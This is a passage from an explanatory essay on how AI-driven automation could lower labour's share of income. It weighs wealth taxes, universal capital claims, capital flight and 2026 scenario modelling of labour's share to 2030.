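As wages shrink as a share of national income, early ownership becomes easier to correct with a tax but harder to undo if the owners must be compensated. To raise a tenth of national income from capital, a government must take 25% of capital income when capital's share is 40%, but only about 11% when it is 90%. Buying half of all capital at 20 times its yearly income would cost four times national income at the 40% share and nine times at the 90% share. Higher returns would probably lower the multiple of 20.

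In Wossnig's simulation, wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth (0 is complete equality, 1 is one person owning everything) from about 0.63 to 0.15. Income taxes that paid for a universal income left it almost unchanged. But the simulation assumes that a 2% wealth tax leads people to hide or reclassify only about 1.5% of taxable wealth, which looks optimistic.

Voters also may not use their power this way. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes that welfare payments have not stopped workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populist parties. Even a successful programme needs defending, because owners gain if payments grow more slowly than their profits. Growiec and colleagues see an advantage in giving everyone an equal claim on capital itself, because the claim would grow automatically with the economy. People would have to be barred from selling these claims, or ownership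 would concentrate again.

### From costly to impossible

Early ownership would become impossible to reverse only if nobody with an interest in changing it could enforce a change. A low wage share would not by itself create that situation. It could arise if owners, or a government allied with them, controlled automated armed forces and police that no elected body could command. Those forces would also have to remain under their control for decades and withstand foreign rivals.

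Capital flight could have a similar effect without a dictatorship. Governments can now pressure tax havens because the havens' economies are small. Trammell and Patel warn that in a fully automated economy, a country that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow all the others combined and ignore their sanctions. Voters elsewhere could still pass taxes, but those taxes would raise little. This scenario requires robots to be productive almost anywhere and the host country to keep refusing to tax them.

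Neither condition holds at present, and labour's share of income has not collapsed. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share has reached 44% in the American non-farm business sector, though it is lower and has changed less in the economy as a whole. With the remaining 56% going to labour, the group in the earlier example would receive 46% of income, up from 44%. Some of the change may have little to do with automation. Wossnig cites research by Matthew Rognlie that attributes much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing and to companies setting prices further above their costs. But Growiec and colleagues cite a study that found AI development lowering labour's share across European regions.

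Labour's share of income could fall much more within a few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. In the extreme one, labour's share falls from 60% to 45% and unemployment reaches nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Output in that scenario is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Workers' total pay is only 0.5% higher, while capital income is 81% higher, according to the website The State of AI, which cites the paper's tables.

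These are scenarios, not forecasts. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the model omits government responses and any fall in consumer demand. Even on the extreme path, almost nine in ten people in the labour force would still have jobs in 2030, and governments could still tax their wages.
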